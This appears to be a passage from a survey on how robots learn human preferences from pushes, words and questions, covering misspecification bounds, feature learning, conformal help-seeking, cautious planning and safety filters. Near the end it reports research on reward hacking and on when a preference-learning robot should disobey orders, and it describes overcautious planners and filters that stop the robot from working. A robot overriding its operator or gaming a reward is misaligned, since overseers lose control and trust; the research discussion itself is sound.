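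Learning the bias itself from behaviour is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to learn both a person's objective and their biases from one stream of behaviour (reviewed in Skalse and Abate, 2024, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). A person who pushes a mug down may want it low and be acting sensibly, or may want it high and always do the opposite of what they want. The robot needs something besides a preference for simplicity to rule out the second explanation.

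### How much small errors matter

No model of a person will be perfect, and Hong and colleagues show that even a tiny error in the model can make a robot badly wrong about what the person wants. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. The robot sees them pick 1 and infers that they like high numbers. In fact they like low numbers but greatly overrate a tiny range of options next to 1. The range is so narrow that they rarely pick from it, so their overall behaviour is almost the same as the robot's model predicts, even though 1 is one of their most probable choices. Hong and colleagues also prove that in any task with continuous actions, a similarly small error in the model can make the squared error in the inferred weights, which describe what the person wants, more than half of the largest possible.

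Hong and colleagues think such a contrived person is unlikely to exist, and the bound they prove under stricter conditions is more encouraging:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

The divergence is a KL divergence, averaged over the situations the person gets into. One condition is that a single set of weights fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of any action, plotted against the weights, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c, for both the real person and the model. The guarantee also covers only the average over many possible datasets, so an unlucky set of recorded actions could still mislead the robot.

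Log-concavity can fail in ordinary situations. For example, if going up leads to a choice of two prizes, worth θ and 10 − θ, and another direction leads to a prize worth 6, a sensible person goes up only if θ is below 4 or above 6. The probability of going up therefore falls and then rises as θ increases. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample with the same pattern.

Even when the conditions hold, the limit can be too loose to be useful. For a person who misjudges the effects of their actions, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by the size of the misjudgement times

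2 × number of actions × largest reward / (1 − γ)²

The discount factor γ sets how much the person values a reward that comes one step later. The grid world has five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a γ of 0.98, which makes this multiplier 75,000. Moves go in the wrong direction 30% of the time. If someone believes the figure is 29.5%, the bound on the divergence is already 750. The guarantee then allows an error larger than the range of rewards the robot considers, unless c is above about 170.

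The experiments are therefore more reassuring than the bound. The error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the error in the model, both for simulated people who were short-sighted and for those who underestimated the randomness in their environment. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the lunar-landing game, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the robot's model became more like these players, its estimate of where they wanted to land improved steadily. But the robot had only one number to infer, and the researchers represented all ten players with a single network that imitated them.

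These results are compatible with those of Chan and colleagues, because a robot can do badly with the wrong type of model of a person and still improve steadily as the model becomes more accurate.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error by the squared distance between weights. Weights of (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) are close together but express opposite preferences. Weights of (1, 0) and (100, 0) are far apart but rank every behaviour in the same order. Their measure rescales the objectives before comparing them. It is zero only when two objectives rank all behaviours identically, and its maximum is 1.

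They prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including the noisily rational one, can guarantee a small error by this measure if the person deviates from the model even slightly. The proof requires a hypothesis space that includes every objective of some fixed size. Part of the reason for the result is that a person who barely prefers a low mug behaves almost exactly like one who barely prefers a high mug, yet their preferences are opposites by this measure. A robot that confused the two would do little harm, since neither cares much, so the result is less alarming than it seems.

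The results about discount rates and about how actions affect the world are harder to dismiss. If the robot assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5, which is about the error expected between two unrelated objectives. The proof uses objectives that add a bonus when the person reaches a place and subtract it when they leave. With one discount rate, the two amounts cancel and don't affect behaviour. With a slightly different rate, a small part of the bonus remains, and if the bonus is large enough, that part outweighs everything else in the objective.

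A wrong β, by contrast, does no harm by this measure, because it makes the inferred rewards too large or too small but leaves their order unchanged. But this assumes that the robot has observed the person's behaviour completely. After only one or two pushes, β still determines how sure the robot becomes.

Skalse and Abate suggest that a narrower hypothesis space might avoid some of these problems. An arm with weights only for height and tilt probably can't represent an objective with huge bonuses that cancel out, so a small error in the discount rate may do less harm. But they add that the narrower space must still contain the person's true objective. A short list of features may therefore protect the robot from errors in its model of the person, but make it more likely to lack the feature the person is trying to correct.

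## Adding what is missing and asking the person

When none of a robot's features explains a person's push, the robot can avoid learning something false by lowering its confidence, but it still carries the mug at the wrong angle. To correct the angle, it needs a feature that measures it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot stops when its confidence drops and asks the person to teach it the missing feature.

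Bobu and colleagues ask the person for feature traces instead of full demonstrations of the task. A demonstration mixes together everything the person cares about, so the robot would have to work out what matters and how much it matters at the same time. In a feature trace, the person moves the arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, they hold the gripper above the laptop and draw it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They repeat this from other heights and in other directions.

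### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

A neural network learns to give every position of the arm a value between 0 and 1 for the new feature. The value should fall along each trace, starting near 1 and ending near 0. If the arm passes through position a before position b, training makes the following probability as high as it can:

P(a has more of the feature than b) = exp(value of a) / (exp(value of a) + exp(value of b))

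Because the values stay between 0 and 1, this probability never exceeds 73%, so the model tolerates a hand that sometimes drifts back. Every pair of positions on a trace provides a comparison. The traces in the robot experiments had 39 positions on average, and ten traces of that length give 7,410 comparisons. Another 90 comparisons train the network to give all the traces the same starting value and the same ending value. These comparisons still come from only ten movements, so it matters that the movements cover different parts of the space.

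The robot then adds the feature to its list with a weight of 0 and uses the push it couldn't explain to update that weight. Suppose that push reduced closeness to the laptop by 0.4 and α is 1. The weight becomes −0.4, and the robot plans a path that stays further from the laptop.

Bobu and colleagues first tested this with traces from an expert on a real arm and compared it with a network that learned the whole objective from demonstrations. Feature traces produced objectives closer to the true one at positions throughout the arm's reach, including many far from any trace, even though the demonstrations contained more positions, 61 on average.

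However, the network performed poorly when its input combined the positions of the arm's joints and the objects with the orientation of the gripper, because position and orientation were correlated in ways unrelated to the feature. The researchers therefore gave it only the positions or only the orientation. To choose between them, someone had to know in advance whether the missing feature depended on position or orientation, and a robot doesn't have that information when it has just failed to explain a push.

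Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features to a simulated arm, which they dragged with a cursor because of the pandemic. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to those of an untrained network. They did not differ significantly from the expert's (p = 0.096), though a study of 12 people could easily miss a modest difference. The researchers also told participants which features to teach, whereas someone who has just pushed an arm away may not know exactly what bothered them. Bobu and colleagues point out that a feature such as comfort might be too abstract to teach with traces.

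Low confidence can also come from a clumsy push, and the robot might then waste the person's time by asking for ten traces of a feature it already has. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the journal version of the work, describes an alternative in which the person teaches each feature separately before the task and only then demonstrates how to combine them. This method doesn't depend on detecting a failure.

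### Rearranging the scene

A person using feature traces to teach a robot to keep coffee away from a laptop first has to hold the cup over the laptop. Ngui and colleagues avoid this by collecting traces in extended reality, where people move a virtual arm that can't spill anything. Their system also lets people give corrections by moving the objects instead of the robot. It replays the robot's motion unchanged while the person rearranges the objects until the motion is acceptable.

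Letting the person move objects, and not just the arm, helps when several objects are close together. If a cup stands beside the laptop, dragging the arm away from one also takes it away from the other. If the person slides only the laptop away, the robot's path and its distance from the cup stay the same, so the correction must be about the laptop. People can also express preferences about how objects relate to one another, which no movement of the arm can show, such as keeping an open cup on the table away from the laptop.

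The researchers' most consistent model describes each object by its position relative to the gripper, its type, and attributes such as "open" or "fragile". Sliding the laptop 20 cm to the left therefore changes the laptop's description in the same way as moving the gripper 20 cm to the right. The network scores every object in the same way and combines the scores.

In a test with a cup beside the laptop, all the models learned from traces of the arm to avoid the area around both objects, although only the laptop mattered. With traces in which the laptop moved, this model learned a feature close to the true one. Two models that learned the relations between objects on their own avoided too wide an area, and Bobu and colleagues' original network failed to connect the feature with the laptop at all. The models that learned relations on their own did better when the task was to avoid the laptop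 only if the cup in the gripper was open.

Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and have not yet tested the method with other people. The method also relies on people moving objects on purpose to correct the robot. If a kitchen robot learned from every object that moved, someone who picked up their laptop to use it would accidentally teach the robot a preference.

### Adding, generalising and removing features in words

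It is often easier to name a feature than to demonstrate it. QuickLAP uses words to interpret a simultaneous push, but only in terms of features the robot already has. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, which uses a remark to change the list of features itself. Suppose a robot is carrying coffee and its list includes distance from a bowl but not from a laptop. The person says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX then prompts GPT-4o to make up to three kinds of edit, in this order:

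1. **Add.** The language model judges whether the current features cover the remark. If they don't, it names a new one, here distance from the laptop, and writes code to measure it.
2. **Generalise.** It infers a broader intention behind the remark, such as protecting electronics, and rewrites the code for any feature that fits, so that distance from the laptop becomes distance from electronic devices.
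3. **Mask.** It judges whether each feature is relevant and removes those that aren't, such as distance from the bowl.

The remark determines which features the robot considers, and demonstrations determine their weights, so FLEX can't learn a weight from a remark like "Stay even further away from the laptop", where the feature is right but the weight is too small.

The researchers compared FLEX with three other systems that use language. ALGAE only adds features, the second system starts with an exhaustive list of features and only removes them, and the third asks the language model to rewrite the whole list in one step. The table gives the average reward in seven grid navigation scenarios, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 is the worst.

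| Edits the scenario required | FLEX | Only adds | Only removes | Rewrites in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

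The researchers built these scenarios around FLEX's three operations, so systems with only one of them could be expected to do worse. The comparison with the system that rewrites the list in one step is more informative, because that system could make any of the edits but did so unreliably. Splitting the job into separate questions seems to help the language model.

The researchers then tested sequences of five corrections with a simulated arm that carried coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. The objects on the table changed after each correction. FLEX learned the right objective after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other systems got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

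Twelve people, five of them with little or no experience of robots, typed their own corrections. They rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. The clear difference between FLEX and the system that only removes features was in understanding intent (p = 0.031). Participants watched the arm in simulation because some of the other systems made it move erratically. The researchers later tested the corrections on real motions by combining them with demonstrations that experts had recorded on a physical arm. FLEX learned the right objective by the end of each sequence, but no participant corrected a physical robot while it was moving.

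#### When generalising goes too far

The researchers decided in advance that the person wanted to protect all electronics, and showed participants the path that this preference would produce, so generalising from the laptop to electronics was bound to be correct. A real person might care only about the laptop, perhaps because it has their work on it. In that case, a robot that also avoids phones takes a few unnecessary detours, but one that avoids all electronics might also keep a mug away from the coffee machine.

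Failing to generalise a warning can be worse than generalising it too far, since the robot may spill coffee on a phone before anyone thinks to mention the phone. Generalising is therefore a reasonable default for warnings, but not for permissions. If someone tells a robot that it can pass close to a plastic bowl, and it concludes that it can pass close to all tableware, it may knock over a wineglass.

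A feature that has become too broad is also awkward to correct, because none of FLEX's operations narrows a feature. The robot would have to remove "electronics" and add "laptop" back, and it might then generalise again. The language model's guesses depend on what people commonly want, and the researchers acknowledge that FLEX fails when a preference is personal or counterintuitive.

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) also uses a language model to infer a broader intention, but does so by comparing behaviour the person preferred with behaviour they didn't. The robot then treats a new object like a familiar one if the two are equivalent under that intention. In four simulated tasks with over 50 unfamiliar objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or by meaning. Such comparisons could also show the limits of a preference, for example if the person preferred a path that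 passed above a phone to one that passed above a laptop. FLEX could get the same information by asking whether the person meant all electronics, but it makes the change without checking.

### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but can't tell whether the person cares about it. Suppose someone demonstrates how to carry a cup ten times. The cup is upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies a lot. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup. Merker and colleagues call their method for telling these apart Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying. It extends the noisily rational model by giving each feature its own β, which represents how consistently the person attended to that feature:

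P(path) ∝ exp(sum over features of β × weight × feature)

If the person doesn't care about the laptop, its weight is zero. If they care but weren't paying attention, its β is close to zero. The product of the weight and β is about zero in both cases, so the robot can't tell them apart from more demonstrations of the same kind.

The robot can still work out which features to ask about. It measures how much each one varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which a person did or did not attend to that feature. It then calculates a probability for every possible set of neglected features:

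P(set | variation) ∝ P(set) × product over features of P(variation in that feature | attended to or neglected)

Suppose the variation in distance from the laptop is four times as probable if the person neglected that distance, and the variation in the cup's angle is ten times as probable if they attended to the angle. If all four sets were equally probable at first, their updated probabilities are as follows.

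| Neglected features | Relative score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10 | 18% |
| Laptop | 4 × 10 | 73% |
| Angle | 1 × 1 | 2% |
| Both | 4 × 1 | 7% |

The robot therefore says it is uncertain about distance from the laptop and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. It assumes a high β for the laptop and a low β for everything else when learning from the new demonstrations, and the reverse for the original ones.

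In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this generally worked better than asking about random features. When the person had neglected one feature, it did nearly as well as a version that was told in advance which one. With two neglected features, the advantage varied more. The simulated people attended only to the features the robot named, as assumed in the robot's model.

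Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real arm by hand. Before each set of three demonstrations, the robot either gave no guidance, carried out the path it currently rated best, or named the neglected feature. The average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the robot showed its path. The differences were statistically significant, but the gain was small. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether it could detect a neglected feature in real demonstrations.

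Most of the benefit came from the separate β values. Without them, the demonstrations people gave after hearing the feature's name lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as the others. When the researchers applied the same β values to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. But those values were justified only for the robot that had named a feature, because it had asked people to think about that feature.

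When the robot's question named one feature, people's demonstrations varied more in the others, which suggests that people paid less attention to those features. A robot that treated these demonstrations like any others might conclude that the person no longer cared whether the cup was upright. This is probably why the separate β values mattered so much.

A question can also suggest a preference. Merker and colleagues' robot asks for a demonstration without checking whether the feature matters to the person, so someone who doesn't care about the laptop may avoid it because the robot mentioned it. They suggest asking first whether the feature matters. Their system also uses a language model to rule out features that a typical person wouldn't care about. This avoids pointless questions, but the robot may never ask about an unusual preference.

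### Asking only when the robot is unsure enough

A robot that asks about everything is tiresome, so it needs a threshold for asking. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, set one using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into sets of answers with a known error rate. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter.

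Their system, KnowNo, has a language model list four possible next steps and adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The language model then gives each option a probability. To decide which options to rule out, the designers first collect calibration scenarios where they know the right answer and calculate

score = 1 − probability the model gave to the right option

The scores from the N scenarios are sorted from smallest to largest. For an allowed error rate ε, the cutoff q is the score at position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number. The robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If one option remains, the robot acts on it, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose.

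For example, with 19 scenarios and an allowed error of 15%, q is the 17th smallest score. If q is 0.8, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 0.2. When the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, the robot keeps both and asks the person which to use. When they have 0.90 and 0.05, it keeps only the plastic bowl and doesn't ask.

The proof assumes that the new scenario is just like the 19 others, so its score is equally likely to fall in any of 20 positions. There is an 85% chance that it falls in the first 17, and in that case the robot keeps the right option.

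#### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the right option in at least a fraction 1 − ε of scenarios, averaged over both new scenarios and the calibration sets that the designers might have collected. Ren and colleagues also use a stricter version, in which they adjust the cutoff so that their particular calibration set of 400 scenarios has a 99% chance of giving the promised rate.

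The guarantee doesn't apply separately to the times when the robot acts without asking. Suppose it asks in 60 of 100 scenarios and always includes the right option when it does. It could then get 15 of the other 40 wrong and still meet the 85% target. Its error rate when acting alone would be 37.5%. The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to each person or each kind of instruction, so a robot could meet the target while doing very well with clear requests and badly with vague ones.

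It also depends on exchangeability, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same when the data are reordered. Independent scenarios from one fixed source meet this condition. The condition may fail when a robot moves to a home where people speak differently, or when it changes its behaviour after learning from corrections and so encounters different situations.

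Decisions within one task also affect each other, since putting away the first item changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole tasks, scoring each task by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. This accounts for dependence between steps, but the tasks must still come from the same source. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that exchangeability is less plausible in sequential settings.

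The guarantee covers success at the task only if the person answers correctly and the robot recognises the objects and carries out the chosen step. In a real kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time, above its target of 85%, but completed the task only 76% of the time.

The language model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, but a poor model leads to more questions. In the kitchen scenarios, KnowNo asked for help 67% of the time with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. A robot that always asked and always offered every option would also meet the guarantee. In a food-sorting test with a target of 75%, KnowNo asked for help in 92% of trials. It completed the task in 74% of trials, compared with 38% for a version that never asked.

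#### Choosing what kind of help to ask for

Yuan and colleagues apply the method to a pretrained robot policy that may be unable to do what the person wants. The robot samples ten possible motions, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model then compares the instruction with these descriptions and a "none of the above" option. If only one motion remains after calibration, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question, and if only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take over.

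The researchers counted each question as one step of human effort because a spoken answer is usually easier than taking over the controls. By this measure, people had to help during 6% of the steps in a task that involved putting a cup in a bin, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to intervene. The guarantee covers whether the robot chooses the right response, including asking for help, but not whether it succeeds at the task. It also assumes that the descriptions are accurate. The robot needs a new calibration after training on people's corrections.

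*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) describes R2-VLA, a system that estimates how far the robot's next action is from what an expert would do and asks for help when the estimate exceeds a threshold. The designers calibrate this threshold directly on task failures. They run the robot on a set of test tasks with each candidate threshold and count the failures. They accept a threshold only if a robot that fails at the maximum allowed rate would be very unlikely to fail so few times.

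Suppose the allowed failure rate is 10%, the designers try ten thresholds on 100 tasks each, and they accept a 10% risk of approving at least one threshold that is too lenient. Each threshold then has to pass at the 1% level. A robot that fails 10% of the time has a 0.8% chance of failing three or fewer times in 100 tasks, and a 2.4% chance of failing four or fewer times, so a threshold passes only if the robot fails at most three times. The designers then choose the passing threshold that led to the fewest requests for help.

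This is closer to what an owner wants to know than whether a set contains the right option, but the example requires 1,000 trial runs. In simulated tasks with three pretrained policies, R2-VLA raised average success by 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points over RICL, the method it builds on, which doesn't ask for help. R2-VLA met its target in most but not all settings. The guarantee also assumes that an expert is always available and that everyone agrees on what counts as a failure. A robot that delivers the mug safely but carries it higher than its owner likes would count as a success.

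### What a question costs

All these thresholds limit how often a robot makes mistakes, but some mistakes matter more than others. Bobu's research page lists a 2026 paper, *Value of Information*, which uses decision theory to determine when language-model agents should ask and when they should act. In a simple version of this idea, the robot asks when

probability of a mistake × cost of the mistake > cost of asking

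If putting a cup on the wrong shelf is 5 times as bad as bothering the person with a question, the robot should ask only when it is more than 20% likely to be wrong. If putting the metal bowl in the microwave is 1,000 times as bad as asking, the robot should ask whenever that likelihood is above 0.1%. With a single error rate for both decisions, it would ask too many questions about shelves or too few about microwaves. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* similarly recommends calibrating decisions separately when some failures are worse than others.

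How much a robot's question disrupts a person depends partly on timing. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which interruptions in the middle of a computer task led to more errors and anxiety than interruptions at natural breaks. People can also mind interruptions that have little effect on their work. *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023) reports that people rated an interrupting robot as significantly less helpful, although their performance on a secondary task fell only slightly.

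Waiting until the task is over also has a drawback, because people have to remember what they were doing and why. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people tidied objects in a simulated home. In one condition, participants decided what to teach a robot about their belongings. In the other two, the robot asked questions, such as who owned a cup, either during the task or afterwards. Questions at either time made it easier to keep track of what the robot still needed to know. Questions during the task also reduced the need to recall the context, and 11 participants ranked this condition first. However, some felt interrupted, and overall workload did not differ significantly between the three conditions. A robot might do best to let each person choose when it asks.

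Frequent questions could also tire people and make their answers less accurate. Ren and colleagues assume that people always answer correctly. If a tired person chose the wrong option one time in ten, a robot that asked questions in 60% of scenarios could have a success rate of 79% instead of its 85% target. The robot would then need to ask more questions to make up the difference, which would tire the person further.

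Asking also can't help with mistakes the robot doesn't know it is making. In Terashima and colleagues' system, people press a button to tell a robot waiter that something has gone wrong, and a language model works out what. The robot succeeded on 21 of 38 orders (55%) without the button and 43 of 50 (86%) with it. But the button rescued only eight of those 43 orders. Without them, the success rate would have been 70%, compared with 55% for the separate group of people who had no button, so about half of the improvement probably had some other cause. Some people also failed to notice the robot's mistakes, even though they were watching it closely.

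Unlike asking, inferring from a push requires nothing more from the person, and the robot can respond immediately. Asking is more valuable when a wrong guess would have lasting effects, such as when the robot is about to add a feature that will influence many later tasks. The robot can often wait to ask such questions until the mug is on the table.

The robot may not have time to ask a question when its current movement depends on the answer. QuickLAP already takes several seconds to process a remark, and a question adds the time the robot needs to speak and the person needs to think. Teaching takes even longer, with a single demonstration lasting about 16 seconds in Merker and colleagues' study. Pausing gives the person time to answer, but if the mug is tilted over a laptop, it will keep spilling while the robot waits.

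## Acting while the goal is still uncertain

If a robot can't wait for an answer, it has to move while it is still unsure what the person wants. Suppose the arm can carry the mug over a laptop or take a longer route around it. The robot estimates an 80% chance that the person doesn't mind the route over the laptop and a 20% chance that they mind it a lot. The table shows invented scores for both routes.

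| Route | Score if they don't mind (80%) | Score if they mind (20%) | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 10 | −20 | 4 | −20 |
| Around the laptop | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

A robot that plans on its single best estimate, as Bajcsy and colleagues' arm does, considers only the 80% case and goes over the laptop. A robot that uses the average score goes around it, and so does one that picks the route with the highest worst-case score, like Losey and O'Malley's cautious planner. If the probability that the person doesn't mind rises to 95%, the short route's average becomes 8.5 and the averaging robot switches to it. The worst-case robot still goes around because it ignores how probable each objective is.

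Averaging a path's score over the possible objectives uses their probabilities but can hide how uncertain the robot is. When the objective is a weighted sum of features, a path's average score equals its score under the average weights. A feature whose weight is certainly 0.1 therefore counts the same as one whose weight is equally likely to be 1.1 or −0.9. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses worst-case planning for this reason.

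### Treating a written objective as evidence

Inverse reward design is about objectives that engineers write, not ones that a robot learns from pushes. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice gives a robot weights for grass, dirt and its destination. She doesn't think of lava, and the robot later drives into some. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' solution is to treat what Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants:

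P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × true reward of the behaviour they produce in training)

The training maps contain no lava, so every possible weight on lava leads to the same behaviour there. What Alice wrote is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot stays as uncertain about that weight as it was at the start. The robot then samples sets of weights from its belief and picks the path whose lowest score across those sets is highest. Similarly, if an engineer tunes a robot arm in a laboratory without laptops, a weight of 0 on laptops doesn't mean that people won't mind the arm passing over theirs.

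In simulations where lava covered 5% of the map, the cautious robot reliably avoided it when it had a separate feature for each type of terrain. When the cautious robot had only 50 raw measurements and no lava feature, it did better than a robot that took the written objective literally. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into grass, dirt and destination, because the classifier could mistake lava for the destination.

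#### When caution stops the robot

A cautious robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including good things such as a giant pot of gold, an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. This problem gets worse as the robot considers more objectives, because almost any movement is terrible under at least one of them.

Worst-case planning also depends on where each objective's zero is set. Adding 30 to both scores in the column for a person who minds doesn't change which route that person prefers. But it raises the short route's worst score to 10, while the long route's stays at 8, so the robot now goes over the laptop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore score each path relative to a reference. If the reference is the starting position, the robot tends to stay there when it is very unsure. In their tests, the typical behaviour from training worked better as a reference. They think this is because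 the test maps resembled the training maps.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes risk-averse planning more broadly, as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the possible objectives. For example, the robot could subtract half a standard deviation from each route's average reward. In the table, the short route would then score about 5.2 at 95%, so the robot would still go around the laptop. At 99.5%, the short route would score about 8.8, and the robot would go over the laptop. Unlike the worst-case robot, it can eventually become sure enough to take the short route.

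Engineers can repair a doubtful objective instead of planning around it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, have people compare behaviour that the written objective produces with behaviour from a safer reference policy. A network then learns a correction, mainly by lowering the reward for behaviour people rejected. This method needed far fewer comparisons than learning an objective from scratch. Unlike inverse reward design, it doesn't assume that the written objective leads to nearly optimal behaviour in training. But people have to see bad behaviour before they can reject it, so this kind of repair belongs in simulation or supervised practice.

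### Limits that learning can't change

Cautious planning can't guard against a danger missing from every objective the robot considers, so designers also set limits that no correction can change. A speed cap reduces the damage from a collision whatever goal the arm is pursuing, since halving its speed cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter. A force cap limits how hard the arm can press on someone it hasn't detected. A forbidden zone removes some paths from the planner's options, whereas a large enough weight on short routes could outweigh a penalty of 20 for entering the zone.

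Defining a forbidden zone isn't enough, because a moving arm can't stop instantly. An arm moving towards the zone at 1 metre per second, and able to slow down by 5 metres per second every second, needs 10 cm to stop. If it is 8 cm away, it can no longer avoid entering. A safety filter is software that monitors the planned actions and overrides them before the robot reaches a point where it can't stop in time.

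One common type of filter uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory. Designers first define a failure set, which contains the states the robot must never enter, and a margin that is positive outside the set and negative inside it. The filter then calculates a value for every state:

value = the smaller of (margin now, highest value that any action can reach next)

A state's value is the smallest margin the robot will ever have from that state if it does its best to stay safe. For the arm that is 8 cm from the zone, the value is −2 cm. If the arm were 15 cm away, the value would be 5 cm. The filter predicts the state that the planned action would lead to. If that state's value is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the safest action available.

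#### Filters for spills

A margin is easy to define for distance but hard for spilling. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) used a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions from camera images. They trained it on 1,300 recordings of an arm and an open bag of sweets, and labelled the images that showed a spill. A second network learned the margin from those labels, and the filter learned its values from the world model's predictions.

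They tested the filter on a robot that had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it lifted open bags from the wrong end. The robot spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved only one sweet each. The same filter didn't interfere with a robot that had learned to lift the bag properly. It also worked with bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills with two varieties of another brand, whose bags were stiffer.

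*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) reports a test of a similar safeguard against collisions. The success rate was 61.1% with or without the safeguard, but the collision rate over 18 runs fell from 27.8% without it to zero with it. This is encouraging, although a robot that collided in 15% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of going 18 runs without a collision.

Filters can also stop a robot from doing its job. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows a filter that prevented a spill by keeping the robot from lifting the bag at all. A smoother kind of filter steps in earlier but changes the robot's actions less. It lets each action use up at most a fixed share of the remaining margin, for example 20%, so a margin of 10 cm could shrink to 8 cm in one step and 6.4 cm in the next. Among the allowed actions, it picks the one closest to the one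 the person or the planner chose.

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of filter with 83 people in a racing simulator. One group drove with a smooth filter, one with a filter that took over at the last moment, and one without help. The smooth filter was active more of the time (30.3% against 19.7%), but its average change to the driver's input was about 40% smaller. Drivers with the smooth filter felt more in control than those with the last-moment filter and had fewer failures than unassisted drivers. Their sense of control did not differ significantly from that of unassisted drivers, but with only 25 to 29 people per group, the study could have missed a modest loss. Oh and colleagues also warn that drivers may come to rely on the filter and not develop their own skills.

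If a robot learns from corrections while a filter is running, it should learn from what the person tried to do, not from the filtered movement. Otherwise it could mistake the filter's changes for the person's preferences.

#### Harms nobody encoded

A filter protects only against the failures its designers included. One trained only on spills would let an arm press a hot mug against someone's hand if no coffee spilled. Nakamura and colleagues note that the world model must also be able to predict the failure, so its training needs some examples of failures. Gaps in the training can also make a filter too cautious. When the researchers trained a simulated car's world model without any right turns, the filter treated failure as unavoidable in positions where the car could escape only by turning right.

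*AnySafe* (2025) lets a user forbid an outcome while the robot is in use by providing an image of that outcome, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) explores limits that people set in words. Such limits make it easier to rule out a forgotten harm, but the robot has to interpret them correctly. For instance, an image of coffee spilled on a laptop could lead the robot to avoid all spills, or only spills on that laptop.

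Telling a robot to be safe is a poor substitute for a specific limit. *SafeStage* (2026) reports that four pretrained robot policies finished the task but broke a safety requirement in 23.9% of all attempts. A generic safety reminder in the instructions improved this only slightly.

### Whether a robot should simply obey

A filter that stops a person from yanking up a bag of sweets disobeys them, probably for a good reason. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines when a robot that learns preferences should also disobey. In the paper's model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions. The robot can follow every order literally, or it can infer the person's weights from the orders and take the action that scores best under its estimate.

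If the robot's model is right, acting on the average of its belief about what the person wants is provably at least as good, in expectation, as obeying, and better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. The advantage comes entirely from the orders the robot disobeys, so a completely obedient robot can't have it.

The result can reverse when a feature is missing. Suppose a robot's only feature is height, and it can carry the mug at 10, 20 or 30 cm. A positive weight favours 30 cm and a negative one favours 10 cm. If the person orders 20 cm because there is a vase below and a lamp above, only a weight of zero is consistent with the order, and that weight makes all three heights equally good. A robot with any other weight will disobey and hit either the vase or the lamp.

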